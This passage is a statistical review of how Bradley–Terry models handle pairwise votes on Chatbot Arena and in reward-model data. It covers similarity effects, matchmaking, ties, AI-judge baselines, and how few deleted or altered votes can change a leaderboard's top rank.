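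Bakshi and colleagues note that the Arena result may not apply to reward models. Arena scores a chatbot across all prompts, and part of the effect there may come from related chatbots doing well on the same prompts. A reward model compares answers to one prompt, so that cause is absent.

They tested the idea on the 2020 summarization comparisons, which used summaries from 81 sources, including people and models with up to 13 billion parameters. The fit assumed that each summary had the same underlying quality in all its comparisons. It also allowed for differences between labelers, an advantage for the summary shown first, and differences in how much each source's summaries vary in quality. The multipliers are relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's.

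| Pair of summaries | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and settings | 1.17 | 1.08 to 1.24 |
| Two versions of one model | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.12 |
| Two sizes of one family | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Two different families | 1.04 | 0.97 to 1.14 |

The first row alone supports the idea, but the combined multiplier may partly reflect differences between the splits. It is higher than the multiplier for either the training split, 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08), or the validation splits, 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18). If the same effect were present in both, the combined multiplier should fall between those two.

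Other checks also count against similarity as the cause. Among pairs of model-written summaries, the multiplier fell by about 7% for each standard deviation of similarity in meaning, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Labelers were less confident about pairs from the same model than the estimated quality gaps predicted. The method is somewhat imprecise. When Bakshi and colleagues simulated votes with a known multiplier of 1.30, the method estimated 1.40 in one case and 1.31 in another. A more precise run of the fit left the same-model multiplier at 1.16 but raised the different-family multiplier to 1.15, which removes nearly all of the difference.

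Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive. The summaries also come from 2020 models, whose answers differ from those in current training data. MultiPref includes comparisons between two answers from the same newer model, each rated four times, but those ratings alone can't distinguish a wide quality gap from a high multiplier. A better test would first measure the gap independently, by comparing each of the two answers with several others to the same prompt, and then collect repeated votes between the two.

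## How much the misfit changes the ranking

On Arena, the known failures of Bradley–Terry barely change the order of the models. Correcting for the similarity of related models moves a typical score by about 2 Elo points, which is generally enough to swap only models with close scores. Chance, the choice of opponents and the adjustment for long answers can all change the order more. The misfit distorts the predicted odds between two particular models more than it distorts their order. For reward models, there is still no good measurement of how many answers the misfit puts in the wrong order.

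### What a false model estimates

Suppose models i and j have a true win rate pᵢⱼ, and their battles make up a share qᵢⱼ of all votes. With unlimited votes, the Bradley–Terry scores are the ones that minimize

Σ qᵢⱼ [ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / p̂ᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) ln((1 − pᵢⱼ) / (1 − p̂ᵢⱼ)) ], summed over all pairs

where p̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted win rate. The expression in brackets is the extra log loss from predicting p̂ when the truth is p, and it is zero only when the prediction is right. If no scores can match every win rate, the fit settles for the smallest weighted total. Errors on pairs that meet often count for more, and so do errors on lopsided pairs. An error of 3 percentage points costs about five times as much near 95% as near 50%.

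Tang and colleagues use this to prove when the resulting order is still meaningful. At the minimum, the errors in each model's predicted win rates cancel out:

Σⱼ qᵢⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̂ᵢⱼ) = 0 for every model i

Now suppose that some models appear more often than others, but that no model draws particular opponents. Then qᵢⱼ is the product qᵢqⱼ, where qᵢ measures how often model i appears. Dividing by qᵢ gives

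Σⱼ qⱼ pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ qⱼ / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The left side is model i's average win rate. The right side is the same increasing function of sᵢ for every model, so a model with a higher average win rate must also have a higher score. Uniform matchmaking, where every pair meets equally often, is a special case.

Ranking by average win rate gives the true order under strong stochastic transitivity, but it may not under weak stochastic transitivity, as with the 300 votes in the first section.

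Arena's matchmaking doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, because it tends to pair strong models with other strong models. The site reweights the votes to compensate, but reweighting can't help when two models have never been compared. In the version of the 2024 log that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* analyzed, only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had been compared. For the other 58%, the two models' scores depend entirely on their results against other opponents.

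### How matchmaking can choose the winner

A cycle shows the effect of matchmaking most clearly, because it has no true order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The table gives the fitted scores in Elo points, with the average set to zero.

| How often the pairs meet | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 14 | −14 | 0 | A, C, B |
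| A–B ten times as often | 30 | −30 | 0 | A, C, B |
| A–B almost always | 35 | −35 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B–C almost always | 0 | 35 | −35 | B, A, C |

When nearly all the battles are between A and B, the fit has to match A's 60% win rate against B, which puts A 70 points above B. C beats A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it wins half its battles and lands midway between them. The resulting order of A, C, B contradicts two of the three head-to-head results, because C usually beats A and B usually beats C. The voters are the same in every row, and collecting more votes with the same matchmaking would only make the resulting order look more certain.

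Skewed matchmaking can also reverse a true order. Tang and colleagues built an example with five players whose win rates satisfy strong transitivity, but only four pairs meet. The first player plays the second, the third beats the fifth 99% of the time, the second beats the fourth only 70% of the time, and the fourth beats the fifth only 51% of the time. The second player would also beat the fifth 99% of the time and the third 60% of the time, but never plays either.

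The fit puts the third player about 640 Elo points above the second, which implies the third would win 98% of their games, when the actual rate is 40%. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and resampled them 100 times to get margins of error. The two players' ranges were far apart, so an analyst would have called the wrong order statistically certain.

Arena is much better connected than this. In the 2024 log, each model had met about 54 others on average. Earlier estimates put the excess error in Bradley–Terry's win rates at about 2 percentage points per pair, or 14 Elo points for evenly matched models. If these errors are random, averaging them over 54 opponents leaves a typical error of about 14/√54, or 2 Elo points, in a model's score. This error depends on which opponents the model met, so more votes against the same opponents would not reduce it.

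The true figure could be higher, because most of a model's battles are against a few of its opponents, or lower, because some of the excess scatter may come from people who vote repeatedly. Either way, it is about as large as the average gap of 2.4 points between adjacent models in the top 15 in November 2026. The choice of opponents could plausibly swap adjacent models but is unlikely to move a model from first place to fifteenth.

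### Corrections for similarity and ties

Bakshi and colleagues measured how much their correction for related models changes the 2024 leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. Ranks calculated with Arena's method changed by at most three places, no two related models swapped places, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999.

A rank correlation near 1 doesn't rule out changes at the top of the list. Among 129 models, swapping first and second place would lower Spearman's rank correlation only to 0.999994, and a correlation of 0.9999 allows about 18 swaps between neighbors. The changes in Elo points are more informative. They are small because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and the correction affects those votes only indirectly.

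In the 2025 release, a correction based on the similarity of the answers moved some models by up to 21 Elo points. The models that moved most were those whose answers were unlike everyone else's. A change of 21 points would be enough to move a model several places on the November 2026 list. But this figure is a less reliable guide than the 2024 figures, because it is the largest move among 53 models and Bakshi and colleagues developed their similarity measures on the same data.

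In a broader comparison, Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of Bradley–Terry and its tie models and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.96 to 1, so even the two most different rankings disagreed on only 2% of pairs, or about 165 of the 8,256. The top models kept their places, and the rankings differed more lower down the list.

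Allowing for correlated noise changed the ranking more than treating ties differently did, although the tie parameters improved the fit more. This makes sense because a tie parameter mostly changes the predicted frequency of ties, while a noise parameter can change how much a model's wins and losses count towards its score.

The models that rearranged the leaderboard the most were no better at predicting new votes, so the changed order isn't necessarily better. When Ameli and colleagues held out a tenth of the data, adding shared noise factors to Bradley–Terry with ties counted as half-wins lowered the typical error from 27.4 to 27.1 wins per pair, but made the predicted probabilities slightly worse on another measure. With ties left out, adding the factors made both measures worse.

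Simulations by Tang and colleagues also suggest that flexible models are unlikely to improve the ranking much. They found a close link between how well a rating method predicted results and how few pairs it put in the wrong order. With plenty of games per player, vector ratings could do better than Elo on both measures. On Arena, flexible models have hardly improved predictions, so there is little reason to expect them to correct many pairs.

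### AI judges and the choice of baseline

Many automatic benchmarks rank models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. If preferences were strongly transitive, any baseline would give the same order, although some would separate the models more clearly than others. Xu and colleagues tested this by using each of their 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two lists. These figures overstate the role of misfit, because each win rate comes from 805 instructions and can easily be off by a percentage point or more, so models with close win rates would swap places by chance. Xu and colleagues don't estimate how many rank changes would happen by chance alone. The figures also count a small swap near the middle the same as a large one.

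Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round robin, in which the judge compares every model with every other and a Bradley–Terry fit combines the results. The method doesn't require the judge to follow Bradley–Terry, because when every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the models by average win rate. Xu and colleagues compared the results with Arena's human ranking from September 2024, with and without an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column converts their Kendall correlations into numbers of pairs.

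| Ranking method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs ordered differently from Arena, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Adjusting for length brought 18 more pairs into agreement with the Arena ranking, while switching to a round robin brought 4 or 5 more. In this comparison, a bias towards long answers distorted the ranking much more than using a single baseline did. The comparison somewhat favors the length adjustment, since the Arena ranking had already been adjusted for style.

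The round robin's improvement comes partly from avoiding intransitivity and partly from reducing noise, since it uses 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues also tried a smaller tournament that places each new model by a kind of binary search, pairing it with opponents close to its current score. On a list of 20 models, each new model faces 5 opponents instead of about 19. Without the length adjustment, this tournament agreed with Arena almost as well as the full round robin did, so a few well-chosen opponents may provide most of the benefit.

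### Deleting a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set is out of the question, so they approximate the effect of each vote:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry to all the votes and pick two models with close scores, one inside the top k and one outside.
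2. Estimate how much deleting each vote would change the gap between them. If the fit gave the actual result a probability p, deleting that vote changes the scores by about −(1 − p)H⁻¹x. Here x has +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other model, and H is a matrix that measures how much information the votes contain about each score.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, up to a set limit. These can involve any models, not just the two in question.
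4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has really changed. If it hasn't, move on to the next closest pair.

Every reversal the method reports is real, because the last step uses an exact fit. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose deletion would also cause a reversal, so its counts are upper limits on the number of deletions needed. The table shows how many deletions were enough to change first place.

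| Votes | Judge | Deleted votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote's influence includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the fit gave to the outcome. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 look at the two votes, and it judged both atypical of what users would prefer.

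The result mostly shows that the two models were practically tied. For a model with 5,000 battles, deleting a loss that had only a 10% chance of happening raises its score by about 0.16 Elo points. Deleting two such losses raises it by about a third of a point, while the standard error of the score is about 5 points. An ordinary new batch of votes could reverse a lead that small, even if every voter followed Bradley–Terry exactly.

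Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench holds up better because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also has only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them. Basketball data supports the second explanation. In their test, deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team, and careless voting can't be the cause because game results don't come from votes.

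*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing and adding votes. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, the search needed 5 deletions, 3 reversals or 9 additions to change the leader. Reversing a vote has more effect than deleting it because it removes one result and adds the opposite one.

They needed 5 deletions where the earlier work needed 2, and 179 on WebDev Arena where Huang and colleagues needed 18. Different treatments of ties may explain part of the gap, but so would a search that misses the smallest set of votes that would work. They also found that 12 reversals were enough on WebDev Arena, so 179 deletions looks far from the minimum. The safest reading is that small sets of votes can change first place, but that the exact counts are not reliable measures of how fragile a leaderboard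 is.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter change, in which the lower-ranked model finishes far enough ahead of the higher-ranked one that their confidence intervals don't overlap. This took about 13 times as many actions on average. For 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19.

The full ranking is much harder to change. Thirty reversals chosen to do the most damage lowered Kendall's τ to about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Thirty well-chosen deletions changed about 6 pairs, and random changes had almost no effect.

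Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the same Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one by 10 places. If Bradley–Terry held, the other models' true scores would stay the same, and only chance would move their estimates. Some of the movement could therefore be due to misfit. But the deletion also removes thousands of votes, which can move the estimates by chance. Deleting the same number of votes at random would help separate chance from misfit, but that comparison is missing.

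### Uneven sampling, private tests and copies

Some disputes about Arena's rankings concern which models and votes enter the fit, not how the votes are modeled. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized Arena for giving large developers more battles than others and for letting them test several versions privately before releasing one. In Huang and colleagues' summary, the concern is that developers can report only their best version. Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases, and that developers therefore can't simply report their highest test result.

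Private testing can inflate a score even if Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each. Each score has a standard error of about 7 Elo points, so the top-scoring version will look about 14 points better than it is. This advantage disappears if the public score uses only new votes. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the score alongside 27,000 new ones, about 1.4 points remain.

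If the versions really differ, new votes won't remove the whole advantage, because the developer will have picked one that Arena's voters prefer. Whether that is unfair depends on whether other developers had the same chance to choose, which a better noise model can't determine.

Uneven sampling is more closely connected to the noise model, because the mix of opponents shifts a model's score only if Bradley–Terry is false, as in the cycle above. The earlier timing checks covered only the effect between related models, so uneven sampling could still have other effects.

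*The Leaderboard Illusion* checked for noise on Arena by submitting identical copies of a model, and the copies received different scores. With 3,000 votes each, two identical models would typically score about 10 Elo points apart from noise alone, which is more than enough for other models to rank between them.

Copies can also change the order of the other models, but only if strong transitivity fails. In the 60% cycle above, the three models are tied. Suppose A's developer submits an identical copy of A, every pair meets equally often, and voters' preferences stay the same. C beats both copies 60% of the time, so it moves into first place, 17 Elo points above them. B loses to both copies 60% of the time and falls 17 points below them.

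Under strong transitivity, adding copies can't do this, because a better model does at least as well against the copies as a worse one does. The risk on Arena is therefore limited by how far the votes depart from strong transitivity, and the evidence suggests these departures are small.

### The right order with the wrong odds

A leaderboard can rank two models in the right order and still poorly predict how often one beats the other. Bakshi and colleagues give the example of two models from the company 01.AI. Their scores imply that yi-large-preview should beat yi-large 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. But it won 65% of the 229 decisive votes between them, which corresponds to a lead of 108 points.

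The difference matters to a developer deciding whether an update was worth the effort, because a 55% win rate looks like a marginal improvement and 65% looks like a substantial one. The correction for related models fixes some of this error without changing the order, so it can be useful even when the rank correlation is close to 1.

In the 2024 log, the variance in results for pairs of models was 1.71 times what chance would produce. If the excess comes from votes that aren't independent, standard errors that assume independence should be √1.71, or 1.31, times as large. A lead of 2.2 standard errors would then shrink to 1.7 and no longer be significant at the 5% level. The scores and their order would not change.

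If the excess comes instead from real differences between pairings, the usual margins are about right for the opponents a model met, but they don't cover how its score would change against other opponents. Telling the two explanations apart would require grouping votes by person and session, which the 2024 log allows at least in part.

Arena uses confidence intervals to decide which models share a published rank, so intervals that are too narrow separate models that should be tied. Huang and colleagues found that these ranks can also be fragile. In some of the datasets, deleting a small share of the votes was enough for a model to lose sole first place.

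### Rankings of answers

When a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, the harm from a wrong order depends on how the developer uses the ranking. If the developer uses it to pick the best of several answers, a swap matters only when it changes which answer comes first. Even then, the harm is small if the two answers are nearly equal. For example, if people would choose the rejected answer 52% of the time, they would still choose the selected one 48% of the time.

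Training a chatbot on the rewards is riskier because training repeats the same error many times. Scattered swaps in the ranking of similar answers may largely cancel out, but if the misfit consistently raises the rewards of one kind of answer, the chatbot will learn to produce more of that kind.

The theorem about average win rates gives little assurance that reward models rank answers correctly. It requires each answer to be compared with a broad and similar mix of other answers, but most answers in the training data are compared with only one or two. If a mediocre answer beat a terrible one and a good answer lost to an excellent one, the network has to infer from the text that the good answer is better than the mediocre one.

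The test in the previous section did not settle whether votes between two answers from the same chatbot are more decisive than other votes. If they are, a reward model would overstate the gaps between those answers. That alone would not reverse the order of two answers that annotators compared directly, but it could change how each ranks against answers from other sources. The two studies of deleted votes mention reward models as another use of Bradley–Terry but test only leaderboards.

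The RewardBench results in the previous section show that a different kind of reward model orders at least some pairs of answers differently, but they don't show that Bradley–Terry's noise assumption is the reason.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by training two reward models on the same preference pairs with the same network, changing only the noise model. They would then use each model to pick the best of several answers to new prompts. Because the picks can differ by chance between training runs, they would need several runs of each kind to see whether changing the noise model alters the picks more than repeating the training does. When the two kinds of model pick different answers, people could compare those answers to judge whether changing the noise model improves the ranking.
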